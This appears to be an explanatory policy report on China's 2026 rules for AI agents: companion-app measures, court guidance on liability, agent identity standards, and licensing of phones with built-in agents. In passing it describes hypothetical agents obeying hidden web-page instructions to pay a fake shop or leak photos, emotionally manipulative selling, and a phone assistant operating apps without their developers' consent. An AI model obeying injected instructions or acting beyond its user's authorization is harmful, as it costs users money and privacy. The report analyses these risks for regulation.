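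The measures are also narrower than item 5, which covers agents in general. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuous emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. A sales agent that manipulates its user once, without a continuing relationship, might therefore conflict with item 5 but fall outside the measures. The algorithm provisions or consumer law might apply instead.

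Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find the measures' definitions imprecise and would separate the duties of direct and indirect providers. They also object that the measures identify vulnerable people by age alone, and want mental state to count too. A grieving 40-year-old could then receive the special protection that the measures now reserve for the young and the old. The measures do require a company to step in when a user of any age shows signs of suicide or self-harm or faces a major financial loss, and then to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

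The fines are small compared with those for privacy breaches because the State Council caps fines in departmental rules. Since 2021 the cap has been 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation has harmed people's life, health or financial security. Article 30 sets fines close to this cap. The article applies only where no law or State Council regulation already sets a penalty, so a companion app that leaked its users' chats could still face the much higher privacy fines.

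Ethics rules apply to some of the same products before launch. In March 2026 several regulators issued measures that require organizations to set up ethics committees for AI work that may pose ethical risks, according to Latham & Watkins. Some high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need a review by outside experts.

### The end of Doubao's and Qwen's characters

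Doubao and Qwen closed their "AI agents" on 15 July, the day these measures took effect. Doubao let users view and export their characters and conversations until 15 October and said it would then permanently delete the data, according to Ma and Zhang.

These "agents" were chat characters whose personality the user chose and the model played in conversation. Only weeks earlier, Global Times had reported that ByteDance was launching paid Doubao plans with agent capabilities. The closures could still look like a retreat from agents altogether because Chinese apps use the same word, 智能体, for chat characters and for software that carries out tasks.

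The measures are a plausible reason for the closures, but neither company is known to have confirmed this. To keep the characters, the companies would have needed safety assessments, a minors' mode and staff to handle emergencies, for a feature that may have earned little. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, told Ma and Zhang that the companies were probably avoiding misuse by third parties and also cutting investment in a business with limited commercial prospects.

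### A shopping agent that talks like a friend

Now consider an app that combines both meanings of the word. Its agent chats with users every evening, remembers their worries, and buys clothes and groceries for them. The company behind it builds on another firm's model and would meet roughly these layers of regulation:

1. The model maker assesses its model's security and files it with the CAC before offering it to the public.
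2. The app company registers its own product with the provincial cyberspace office, because it uses a model that somebody else has filed.
3. It files the algorithm that chooses products and gives users a way to switch off personalization.
4. Because the agent forms a continuing emotional relationship, the company submits a safety assessment to the provincial office and builds the minors' mode, the two-hour reminder and the emergency procedure.
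5. The app store checks the assessment and the filing before listing the app.
6. The company labels the agent's voice and text and reminds users that they are talking to a machine.
7. It obtains consent to use their data, with a separate consent for bank details.
8. It secures its servers and keeps network logs for at least six months.
9. A licensed payment company moves the money, since the app company may not hold customers' funds without a licence of its own.

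Further rules could apply to offers of payment in instalments. In April 2026, eight agencies issued measures on the online marketing of financial products; these take effect on 30 September and also cover third-party internet platforms, according to the law firm Han Kun's newsletter *汉坤专递* (2026).

The fourth layer is the easiest to avoid. The company could make the agent polite but impersonal and argue that it was a work assistant or customer service tool, which the measures exempt. That argument would probably still hold if the agent remembered a user's shoe size, but probably not if it asked every night about the user's breakup.

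If an agent tells a user that she has had a hard week and deserves a new coat, this might be manipulation under Article 8, but a regulator would have to show that the agent led her into an unreasonable decision and harmed her rights. Buying one coat she could afford would hardly meet that test. A pattern of purchases on evenings when she was sad would be stronger evidence, and the company's own logs might contain it.

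None of these layers covers whether the agent bought what the user asked for. Item 6 of the guidelines addresses that question but is not binding, so a user whose agent bought the wrong coat would have to rely on contract and consumer law. Under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, an order placed through an automated system binds the party that uses the system. The user would therefore probably have to pay the shop, although Chinese consumers can return most online purchases within seven days without giving a reason. This right is much less useful for fresh groceries.

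### Enforcement in 2026

The largest published figures come from the CAC's campaign against abuses of AI applications. In its first phase, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to the July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

Ma and Zhang report that Shanghai's internet office announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant AI agents from platforms. That is almost the same as the national total, so either the national total was attributed to Shanghai by mistake or Shanghai accounts for nearly all of it. Adding the two numbers would count the same removals twice.

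It is also unclear how many of these "products" performed tasks. The violations Ma and Zhang describe include impersonating official bodies, offering vulgar role-play and collecting personal information without permission. The AI company MiniMax removed some agents that facilitated sports gambling. Many of these agents were probably chat characters, which anyone can create in minutes. Beijing's share of the campaign consisted mostly of accounts, with few apps, which suggests that the total depends heavily on what officials count.

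According to Merits & Tree, in February the cyberspace authorities cracked down on false information that carried no AI label, and the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI.

Courts have imposed harsher penalties. In January, an appeal court heard another case about generated content, which Merits & Tree describes as the first Chinese case in which providers of an AI service received criminal sentences over obscene content.

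The clearest case about a task-performing agent is a dispute between businesses. In spring 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held a public hearing on alleged "traffic hijacking" by an AI agent, Merits & Tree reported. Such disputes arise because an agent can use another company's service on a customer's behalf, so the customer never sees that company's advertisements or recommendations. Unfair competition law protects the business that loses the traffic, but offers little to a user whose agent has spent too much.

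None of these reports records a fine against a provider because its agent exceeded a user's authorization.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

Suppose the shopping agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and sends 3,000 yuan to a fake shop. The user can report the fraud to the police, but the criminal may be impossible to find. She would then want compensation from one of the companies involved, and each could blame another.

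| Party | Why it might be responsible | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Its model obeyed the hidden instruction | It did not build the agent or give it access to money |
| Agent developer | It let the agent pay an unknown shop without asking | The user had authorized purchases |
| Platform | It distributed the app or hosted the fake shop | It did not know about the problem |
| User | She gave the agent a budget and a payment method | She could not have seen the instruction |

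The Supreme People's Court gave judges their first national guidance on such questions on 7 September 2026, in its *Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under the Opinions, someone who causes harm through AI is liable only if they were at fault, unless a law provides otherwise.

To judge fault, courts should consider how and where people use the system, and how autonomous, transparent and risky it is. They should also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the outcome. These factors would probably favour the user in the fake-shop case, because she could not see the instruction or stop a payment that took a second, and the developer could have required a confirmation for unfamiliar shops.

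Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University welcomes the fault rule because it protects innovation. Companies that have done nothing wrong need not constantly fear liability, Shen said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The drawback is that users normally have to prove the fault, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Exceptions to the fault rule can therefore decide a case. If the agent leaks personal data, the Personal Information Protection Law presumes the company is at fault unless it proves otherwise. A user whose bank details leaked would be in a better position than one whose money went to the wrong shop. Producers are also liable for defective products regardless of fault, so an agent's developer would usually prefer a court to treat the agent as a service. The court's opinions include rules on what counts as an AI product and what counts as a defect.

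Under the opinions, if a generative AI system defames someone, the provider becomes liable when it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. Users who deliberately provoke such content are liable themselves. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026) explains that the drafters borrowed the "safe harbour" for providers from the rules for internet platforms because they considered the two situations very similar. The court's adjudication committee added that a provider that ignores an obvious violation may be jointly liable even without a notice.

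This approach works poorly for an agent's actions. A provider can prevent most of the later harm from a defamatory paragraph by deleting it after a complaint, but it can't undo a completed payment. The notice rule doesn't help determine which precautions the agent's developer took beforehand, which is what matters for an agent.

Earlier court rulings differ on whether providers are liable for false information their AI systems generate. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (Song and Wang, 2026) describes the case of a Mr Liang, who asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot stood by its answer when Liang tried to correct it, and promised him 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the provider was not at fault and was not bound by the chatbot's promise.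 People's Court Daily mentions another case, in which a court held a provider liable after its system invented a criminal accusation.

Liang's case may not apply to shopping agents. The chatbot's promise did not bind its provider, but nobody had authorized the chatbot to make promises. The user of a shopping agent has authorized it to buy, so its order could bind the user.

The court's rule for cars with assisted driving may be a better model. When such a car causes an accident, the driver, the producer and the seller share the damages according to their responsibility. Shen adds that they pay equal shares if nobody can tell their contributions apart. An agent and its user also share control, but the court's rule covers only vehicles.

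Another useful idea from copyright cases is that responsibility should match a party's control and duty of care. Judge Li Jian explained in China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that a copyright owner only has to present preliminary facts, such as a close resemblance between the works. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data and how its model works, because outsiders cannot obtain it. A similar rule for activity logs would help victims of a faulty agent.

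Open-source developers get more protection. According to People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026), courts may find developers not liable if they offer code modules for free and have publicly explained the modules' functions and security risks. Shen reasons that these developers charge nothing and cannot control what others do with the code. This is fair to volunteers, but it could leave a person who installed OpenClaw at home with nobody to sue. A company that sells a hosted version would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

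Lawyers still see large gaps. Fang (2026) argues in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that courts need a more workable standard of fault and clearer limits to the exemptions for open and closed models. Sarah Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts sometimes reached different outcomes before the guidance, and that questions about copyright and model training remain open. The court left both issues out because opinions were too divided.

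For agents, the most important gap is probably that the meaning of authorization is unclear. A developer could argue that a user who set a 5,000-yuan budget accepted the risk of a bad purchase within it. A judge might accept this argument if the agent bought a coat the user dislikes, but reject it if the agent paid a criminal. Until courts decide such cases, a great deal may depend on the wording of the user agreement, which the developer usually writes.

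### Plans for a national AI law

China still had no dedicated AI law in September, as the Supreme People's Court noted when it presented its guidance. China Policy reports that the State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on laws for the healthy development of AI. The plan also covers legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, security and important uses of AI. In July, the NDRC also called for faster work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree.

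These statements do not settle whether China will adopt one comprehensive law or several narrow ones. The State Council's list of subjects would fit several narrow laws, which the lawyer Wang Xinrui expects. Meanwhile, the cities of Xiamen and Hangzhou published their own draft regulations in July, mainly to promote the AI industry.

The most relevant promise for users of agents is in the national five-year plan to 2030, which proposes to "explore" rules for determining the rights and responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users. Those rules could settle who pays for the fake-shop purchase, but the plan doesn't specify which kind of legislation will contain them.

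## Digital identities and common protocols for agents

Rules about who pays for a bad purchase help only if the buyer can find out whose agent took the money. Items 3 and 4 of the guidelines would make that easier. They call for technical standards that let agents from different companies work together, and for registers that record who is behind each agent.

### What items 3 and 4 ask for

Item 3 proposes a system of standards for agents that covers technology, products, data exchange, quality, security and certification. It calls for faster work on the interfaces between agents and the software, online services and hardware they use, and for wider use of standards for connecting agents, such as the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP). A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange. Email works between rival companies because they all follow the same protocols, but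 agents from different companies often don't share one.

A separate sentence of item 3 supports mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare and transport. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) combines the two and reports that the guidelines encourage mandatory standards for AIP in specific sectors. But a mandatory standard for hospital agents could deal only with patient data and not mention AIP.

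In June the market regulator listed AI security standards for finance, education, health and emergency management among those in preparation, according to 证券时报's *智能体互联告别“信息孤岛” 市场监管总局发布7项国标*. Only health clearly matches one of the four examples in item 3, and it is unclear from the article whether any of these standards will be mandatory.

Item 4 is more ambitious, proposing an "intelligent internet" in which agents register on platforms that give them a digital identity, list their abilities and help other agents find them. In Geopolitechs' translation, the platforms would also hold information about each agent's developer, deployment, protocols and compliance certificates. Item 4 calls for research into payments between agents and ways to resolve conflicts, for instance when two agents try to book the last table in a restaurant. It also favours IPv6, the newer internet address system, which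 has enough addresses to give every agent its own.

Item 4 mostly asks for study and exploration, so it does not create a register. Wang Zhiqin, a vice-president of CAICT, told a Beijing conference in early July that the technology, standards and business models of the intelligent internet were all still exploratory. Han Xia, a senior member of an MIIT expert committee, said the intelligent internet was gradually moving from concept to practice, but listed an unclear architecture and the lack of unified identifier protocols among the remaining problems, according to the business news outlet Yicai. Han spoke days after China announced its first national standards on the subject.

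### The seven documents

The State Administration for Market Regulation presented the agent interconnection standards, GB/Z 185-2026, on 26 June. PlusStd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, dates the part on identity codes to 22 May, two weeks after the guidelines. Most of the drafting must therefore have preceded the guidelines, and the work that item 3 promoted was nearly finished.

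| Part | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General architecture | The main groups of functions and how they fit together |
| 2 | Identity code | The format, allocation and management of codes, with one code per agent |
| 3 | Identity management | Registration, accounts, credentials and identity checks |
| 4 | Agent description | How to state what an agent can do, and how to publish and update the statement |
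| 5 | Agent discovery | How to find an agent that can do a given task |
| 6 | Agent interaction | Exchanges between two agents, within a group, or a mixture of both |
| 7 | Tool invocation | How an agent calls outside software, and in what data format |

Part 1 divides the functions into five "domains", according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). Users set tasks and receive results, and agents carry out the tasks. A management service handles identities and credentials. An interconnection service publishes descriptions, finds agents and passes on messages. The fifth contains the tools and other resources that agents use.

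Parts 2 and 3, the identity code and the credential, are easy to confuse. The code is like a passport number, while the credential is like the passport itself. Anyone can copy the code, so an agent also has to present a credential that others can check. The registration service can suspend or revoke an agent's identity.

### A cake order from start to finish

Suppose a woman asks the agent on her phone to order a chocolate cake for Saturday for at most 300 yuan, and a local bakery has an agent that takes orders. MIIT's explanation outlines what would happen, and *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail. This proposal from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has almost the same five domains, but it is separate from the national standards, which may differ on particular points.

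1. The bakery sends information about itself and its agent to a registration service. The service verifies the agent, opens an account, allocates a code and issues a credential. In the university's design, the code may identify the registration centre, the agent's provider, and the agent and its running copy. The customer's agent also has to register.
2. The bakery submits a description of its agent, with the identity code, what the agent can do and how to contact it. The interconnection service checks that the required fields are there, decides whether to publish the description and makes it searchable.
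3. The customer's agent sends her requirements to the discovery service, which compares them with the published descriptions and returns a ranked list of suitable agents.
4. The customer's agent picks the bakery, and the two agents exchange codes and credentials. Each checks with an identity service that the other's credential is genuine, still valid and neither suspended nor revoked.
5. The customer's agent sends the order, preferably over an encrypted connection. The bakery's agent checks what this customer's agent may ask for, then replies with a price and a delivery time.
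6. The bakery's agent calls the shop's order system, which is a tool under Part 7. The system checks that the agent may use it, reserves a place in Saturday's baking schedule and returns a confirmation.
7. The bakery's agent passes on the confirmation, and the customer's agent tells her that the cake is coming.

If the order also needed a florist and a courier, the customer's agent could put all three merchants' agents in a group and message them together. It could also message each one separately, so the florist would not learn what the cake cost.

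None of the seven parts is devoted to payment. Officials plan a standard for transactions between agents. Until it exists, the customer would presumably pay through an ordinary payment service. In *ACPs*, an earlier paper from the same university, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) expect agents to charge one another as well as their users. For example, the bakery's agent might pay a delivery agent for each cake that arrives on time, rather than for the amount of text the delivery agent processes.

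Officials also want a standard for auditing agents. Liu Xiangang, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, named audit and transaction standards as the key gaps, Xinhua reported in July. If a customer's agent orders a cake from a bakery's agent and the cake never arrives, the customer can use the identity code to find out which bakery to complain to. But the customer also needs a reliable record of what the two agents agreed, and without a common audit standard the two sides' logs may differ.

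The identity checks show that the agent belongs to the registered bakery, but not that the bakery is good or that its description is honest. A verified agent could still send hidden instructions to the customer's agent, although the customer would then know where they came from.

A customer's agent will probably contact only the first few merchants in the step 3 ranking, so whoever runs the discovery service will have some of the power that search engines and shopping platforms have over shops today. *ACPs* predicts that networks of agents could gradually reduce the role of central platforms. That may happen to shopping apps, but the discovery services could become central platforms themselves.

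### What the "Z" means

GB stands for *guobiao*, or "national standard". The prefix GB alone marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guiding technical document, which companies may use for reference. GB/Z 185-2026 is therefore voluntary. MIIT's explanation says that agents "shall" authenticate each other before any interaction, but this is a condition for conforming to the documents, not a legal duty.

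*AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) cites a state television report that the standards are meant to create a unified identity framework for all AI agents. For now, the framework covers only agents whose developers choose to join.

Zhu Meina, a deputy director at the market regulator's standards department, called this form a flexible arrangement for a young industry. Zhu told the June press conference that it leaves room for several technical approaches and for trial and error, 证券时报 reported.

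The identity codes are voluntary for now, but Zhu said the regulator would make the standards for them mandatory when the time was right. Pilot organizations must first test the codes and provide enough practical feedback, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code that follows the Chinese standards, though Zhu gave no date. The regulator would have to decide whether a mandatory standard covers every hobbyist's agent or only agents that deal with the public.

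### Who wrote the standards and who uses them

The China Electronics Standardization Institute organized the drafting under MIIT's guidance. More than 70 leading companies, universities and research institutes took part, with over 100 experts. They received more than 600 public comments and built a prototype to test the main functions.

马 gives different figures in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*: eight documents and more than 30 organizations, including Huawei, Tsinghua University and the software company Inspur. The article lists only seven subjects, so the count of eight is probably a mistake. The lower number of organizations may include only the formal drafters.

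The project began at the World AI Conference in 2025, where the institute and more than 80 organizations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols. Huawei, Tsinghua and China Telecom were among the 27 organizations that began the first pilots of AIP in December 2025. By June 2026, more than 50 companies were running pilots. This gives the standards a base among large technology companies, but the published accounts include no measurements of how well agents from rival companies work together.

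Xinhua reported that a national standards subcommittee assigned the first identity-code nodes at a meeting in Beijing in July. A node is presumably an organization that can allocate codes to agents. By then, more than 2,000 agents in key industries had received codes, according to CCTV. That is few compared with the 100,000 active agents at one company described by Ant Group.

### How the design compares with MCP and A2A

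Developers already had two widely known protocols from US companies. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects AI models to tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets agents assign tasks to one another. In the cake order, MCP could connect the bakery's agent to the shop's order system, while the two agents could communicate through A2A.

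| | MCP | A2A | GB/Z 185-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | Main purpose | Left to other protocols | Part 7 |
| Tasks between agents | Not the main purpose | Main purpose | Part 6 |
| Stating abilities | A tool server lists its tools | An "agent card" lists the agent's skills | Part 4 |
| Finding partners | Lists of tool servers | Agent cards at known web addresses, or catalogues | Part 5, through a discovery service |
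| Proving identity | Existing web login methods | Existing web login methods | Parts 2 and 3, with codes from registration services |

The main difference, shown in the last row, is that the Chinese documents add a common identity system that covers an agent from registration to revocation. The American protocols let the parties to a connection decide whom to trust and how.

In its explanation, MIIT justifies a separate Chinese series by saying that MCP and A2A have not produced a unified consensus and do not fully meet the industry's needs. The first reason is weak, because a new Chinese series does not produce an international consensus either. The second is stronger. *ACPs* points out that MCP centres on tools and A2A on connections within businesses, so neither covers the whole path from registration to a finished task. A company could combine the two and add its own register, but the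 next company might build a different one.

The systems can probably exchange messages with each other. The Beijing researchers write that A2A is one protocol their own design could use for its exchanges. Zhu's remark about accommodating several technical approaches suggests that the national standards might allow this too. If they do, the two agents could negotiate over A2A and present Chinese identity codes when they connect.

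MIIT also seems to expect Chinese companies to keep using MCP. In autumn 2026 it sought comments on proposed industry standards, one of which would set security requirements for applications of MCP. Such a standard would make little sense if the ministry planned to replace the protocol soon. Other proposed standards would cover AI security governance and the classification and basic requirements of agent interfaces. A report carried by Sina on 13 October explains that agents can now read files, query databases and start business processes, so an interface without clear limits makes leaks and unauthorized actions worse.

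Identity systems for agents are harder to make interoperable than message formats, because software can translate an A2A message into another format but cannot produce a credential that a Chinese registration service would accept.

### Traceable agents and their owners' privacy

Traceability would help the victim of the fake shop described earlier. If the shop's agent had a code, the police could ask the registration service who had registered it, and the service could revoke the agent's identity. Other agents that checked its credential would then reject it. Fraudsters would also find it harder to pose as an honest merchant's agent. Criminals could still steal credentials or register through a shell company, but that would take more effort than putting up a website.

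The same system could reveal a lot about ordinary users. *ACPs* proposes to derive an agent's identifier from its owner's digital identity or communication identifier, such as a phone number, and to have telecom operators or other trusted providers issue it. If the customer's agent showed the same identifier to a bakery, a clinic and a divorce lawyer, anyone who obtained their records could link the three visits. The discovery service's operator would know what she had looked for, and the identity service's operator could learn which agents had checked hers.

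The power to revoke an identity has similar risks. A registration service that can shut out a fraudster's agent can also shut out one that helps people find censored news. Chinese internet companies already have to remove content when officials order it, and a registration service would probably have to obey such orders too. The risk depends on how many agents need a code. An agent without one can still work today, but it might not be able to do much if codes became mandatory and merchants' agents refused to deal with it.

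These dangers come from the design and China's existing internet controls. The first codes went to agents in key industries, and none of the reports on them describes the authorities using the codes to watch individuals. The university's 2026 design also recommends privacy controls for monitoring data, but only as something developers "should" support.

Another design from China, the open-source Agent Network Protocol (ANP), handles identity differently. Its white paper (Chang, Lin and Yuan, 2025) provides for multiple decentralized identities and for disclosing as little information as possible. The customer's agent could then use one identity with the bakery and another with the clinic, and the two would have no common code to compare. *ACPs* objects that ANP lacks provisions for checking and managing agents that join the network. Without them, fraud is harder to trace, but no registration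 service can shut an agent out.

A compromise would treat merchants and private users differently. The bakery's code could be public, like a business licence, because the bakery sells to strangers. The customer could have a separate code for each merchant, and only the registration service could link those codes, with a court order. The bakery would still know that a verified agent had placed the order. The customer's privacy would depend largely on whether courts and registration services took the court-order requirement seriously, a particular worry where courts are not independent of the government.

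### The risk of a split

Geopolitechs warns that the global AI environment could fragment much as the internet has if China and the United States develop incompatible agents. It argues that the two sides will need some basic agreement on security protocols, logs, permissions and risk controls, even if they never share all their standards.

Users would notice a split most when travelling. A Chinese traveller's agent might find a hotel in Bangkok whose agent uses A2A but has no Chinese identity code. If the traveller's agent has to reject agents without a code, the hotel must register in China or lose the booking. Large hotel chains could afford to register in several countries, but a family guesthouse probably would not bother.

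There are also signs of convergence. Huawei and Lenovo have joined an association on agent standards at the Linux Foundation, an American organization that hosts open-source projects. Chinese engineers are also taking proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration Infrastructure Architecture* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which engineers from China Telecom, Huawei and New H3C submitted in May 2026, covers the network support that cooperating agents need. *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting agents by what they are trying to do instead of by network address alone. Both are working drafts, which expire after six months unless renewed, and their submission does not imply that the IETF endorses them.

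China is also promoting its own standards abroad. CCTV reports that organizers presented an English version at the World AI Conference in July, with Russian and Arabic versions to follow, and that China plans to work with Southeast Asian countries on adoption. SESEC thinks China will very likely develop its protocols at home and then propose them to international standards bodies such as the ISO. If other countries adopted the standards, the Bangkok guesthouse might be able to get a compatible code from a Thai registration service.

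Countries could also keep separate registers and accept each other's credentials. The Beijing university's 2026 design already allows for this, because the operator of one network of agents can list other networks it trusts, and its agents can then look for partners there. Deciding which foreign registers to trust would be harder than the technical work.

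## Agents built into phones

Phones appear to be the first product for which an agent's identity code is almost a condition of sale. On 6 November 2026 MIIT published a notice that adds the code to the requirements for a network access licence, which manufacturers need to sell phones for use on Chinese networks. The notice also requires manufacturers to assess the risk of fraud, puts upgrades under expert review, and bars agents from operating apps without the developers' consent. That last rule addresses a dispute from the previous winter, when several of China's biggest apps blocked a phone assistant that could operate them by itself.

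### The dispute over the Doubao phone

On 1 December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a phone assistant based on its Doubao model, and ZTE began selling the first phone with the assistant, the Nubia M153. The phone cost 3,499 yuan ($505), and only developers and people in the industry could buy it, according to Li and Lv (2025), in *ZTE Launches First Phone Powered by ByteDance's Doubao AI Assistant*. ByteDance had no plans to make phones itself and was negotiating with several manufacturers. The Doubao app had 172 million monthly users in September 2025 and led the Chinese market for AI apps, according to Caixin Global (2025).

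Phones normally keep apps apart, so a shopping app cannot read a banking app's screen or press its buttons. The Chongqing newspaper 重庆商报 explains that this isolation protects users' privacy and their control over their phones. Doubao could cross these barriers because ZTE had given it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software produce taps, swipes and keystrokes as if a finger had made them. The assistant also took screenshots to see what was on the screen. To order a meal, it could find the search box in a screenshot, tap it, type the name of a dish, look at the results and carry on to the checkout.

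The delivery company did not have to build anything or give permission for this to work. The assistant was therefore useful with many apps from the first day, but the apps' owners had no say in whether it used them.

App companies reacted within days. On 3 December users reported that WeChat had logged them out with a message about an abnormal login environment. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* reports that the apps of Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users to switch the assistant off before continuing. Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) lists four Alibaba apps that were reportedly blocking logins by 6 December: the shopping apps Taobao and Taobao Flash, the second-hand market Idle Fish and the ticket seller Damai. The technology site ManilaShaker adds Alipay,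 the discount shop Pinduoduo and the delivery app Ele.me. People could still use these apps by hand, although some said their accounts had been frozen after the assistant tried to operate them.

The apps' stated reason was security. Caixin Global reported that Tencent, which owns WeChat, denied targeting the phone, and an automatic defence is a plausible explanation. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributes the warnings to the assistant's imitation of human taps, which set off the platforms' security controls. Criminals who take over a phone remotely also produce taps that the owner never made, and a bank has little means of distinguishing those from the assistant's.

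ByteDance agreed to restrict the assistant's most sensitive uses. In a statement on 6 December, it said the assistant would no longer collect the rewards that apps offer people for daily activity, according to Tech Edition (2025). It also withdrew the assistant from banking and payment apps and from competitive games. A week later, it rejected claims in online videos that the assistant could capture a bank's on-screen keyboard. It said the assistant used Android's ordinary screenshot function and could not capture screens that an app had marked as secure, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), whose title mistranslates "Doubao".

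Regulators were also reported to have summoned ByteDance's executives over security and competition, but a source familiar with the matter told TechNode (2025) that the reports were untrue. No regulator is known to have ruled on who was right, so for most of 2026 each app could decide whether to allow the assistant.

### The first licensed phones

The Doubao assistant returned in a phone for the general market. In late August 2026 the Nubia NaviX Ultra became the first "AI agent" phone to receive network access approval, according to Yicai Global's *China Clears Four More AI Agent Smartphones for Network Access*. MIIT approved four more on 29 September. Three were models in Honor's Magic 9 series, and the fourth was the STEPX Neo, from a subsidiary of the AI developer StepFun.

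Honor added an agent-coordination framework to its own operating system, while StepFun's subsidiary designed its phone around a large language model from the start. Doubao still operates other companies' apps directly, so it is probably the most vulnerable of the three to being blocked by those companies.

MIIT approved all five phones before it published the notice, so it could already license such phones under its existing procedure. It may have used them to work out the new requirements. The notice probably matters to their owners too, because it covers upgrades to phones already in use.

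### What the November notice requires

The notice applies to phones, tablets, wearables and other telecom devices that come with an agent installed, Xinhua reported. The notice uses the guidelines' definition of an agent. The licensing rules don't cover an agent installed later on a laptop, such as OpenClaw.

Before a device gets its licence, the manufacturer has to show that the agent works properly with it. The developer tests the agent on each device and operating system under national standards, and lists the compatible models on the agent's settings page. Li Yanzheng, writing in Shanghai Securities News, presents the list as a way to protect users' right to know and to choose. Compatibility also affects safety, because an agent that misjudges where a button is on a folding screen might press "pay" instead of "back".

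The manufacturer must also assess how criminals could use the device for fraud and have its defences tested. This is sensible because a phone agent could make existing scams much faster. A caller posing as a police officer now has to talk a frightened pensioner through every step of a bank transfer, but with an agent, the pensioner might only have to say one sentence to the phone. A useful test would be whether the agent pauses when its user suddenly asks to send all their savings to a stranger.

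According to the notice, as quoted in 每日经济新闻, agents on these devices should carry a unique identity code "with reference to" the national interconnection standards. Those standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that wants a licence would be unwise to ignore them. The privacy problem with such codes is worse on phones, because most phones have only one user.

After licensing, the device on sale must match the one MIIT approved, so companies must report and retest major changes. This stops a company from submitting a cautious agent for testing and then selling a less cautious one.

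Upgrades have their own procedure because manufacturers send them over the air to phones people already own. Li Yanzheng writes that some manufacturers used to release new functions first and do the paperwork afterwards. Now they must give MIIT a plan in advance covering the timing, the number and type of users, and the safeguards. When the upgrade is finished, they submit a report, MIIT has experts assess it and seeks comments, and only then may the company formally offer the service, according to People's Daily Online. The review probably comes after the upgrade because the company first tries the upgrade on a limited number of phones.

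This procedure could delay urgent security fixes. If researchers discover that a hidden line on a web page can make an agent send out its owner's photos, every phone needs the fix that night, without waiting for a panel of experts to meet. The published accounts of the notice mention no fast track for such fixes. MIIT could solve the problem by reviewing new abilities before release and security fixes afterwards.

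The procedure may also miss some of the biggest changes. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Shanghai Securities News that an agent on a device gives a model in the cloud "hands and feet". The company can replace that model on its own servers without sending anything to the phone. The agent might then behave quite differently even though the software on the phone is the same. It is unclear whether this counts as a major change that the manufacturer has to report.

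The last part of the notice covers app stores, which should get developers to declare, with an electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps. An agent may not force its way into an app unless the developer has declared consent, so not replying has the same effect as refusing. Stores may not offer an agent for devices it does not work with. If an agent already on sale is unsafe or has not passed its compatibility tests, the store must have it corrected by a deadline or remove it.

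Most of these requirements give a concrete form to something the guidelines had described only in general terms.

| Aim in the guidelines | Requirement for phones and similar devices |
|---|---|
| Digital identities for agents (item 4) | A unique identity code |
| Agents stay within their authorization (item 6) | No operation of apps without the developer's consent as well |
| Security tests (item 8) | Compatibility tests and a fraud assessment before licensing |
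| Security standards that extend to maintenance (item 9) | An upgrade plan, a report and expert review |
| Testing and recalls in sensitive sectors (item 11) | Retesting after major changes; unsafe agents corrected or removed from stores |

The last row is a loose match because item 11 does not name phones as a sensitive sector. MIIT already licensed phones, so it did not need to settle whether they count as one.

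This is also why the notice can have more effect than its legal rank suggests. Like the guidelines, it cannot create fines, and the reports about it mention no effective date. But the State Council's telecommunications regulations already require the licence, so a manufacturer whose phone fails the tests cannot legally sell it, which is worse than most fines.

The consent rule has a weaker legal footing because app developers do not apply for network access licences. In practice, MIIT can still influence them through Chinese phone makers, which run many of the country's big Android app stores and need a licence for every new model.

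Zhu Keli, who founded a private economic research institute, told People's Daily Online that the notice might slightly raise development and production costs in the short term but would drive out shoddy and unsafe products. Xiang would go further and have agents process data on the device where possible, delete anything sent to the cloud after use, and pass an independent security audit under a mandatory national standard. An outside audit would suit phone agents well because the companies that now test compatibility also want to sell the product.

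### Ordering dinner without the app's consent

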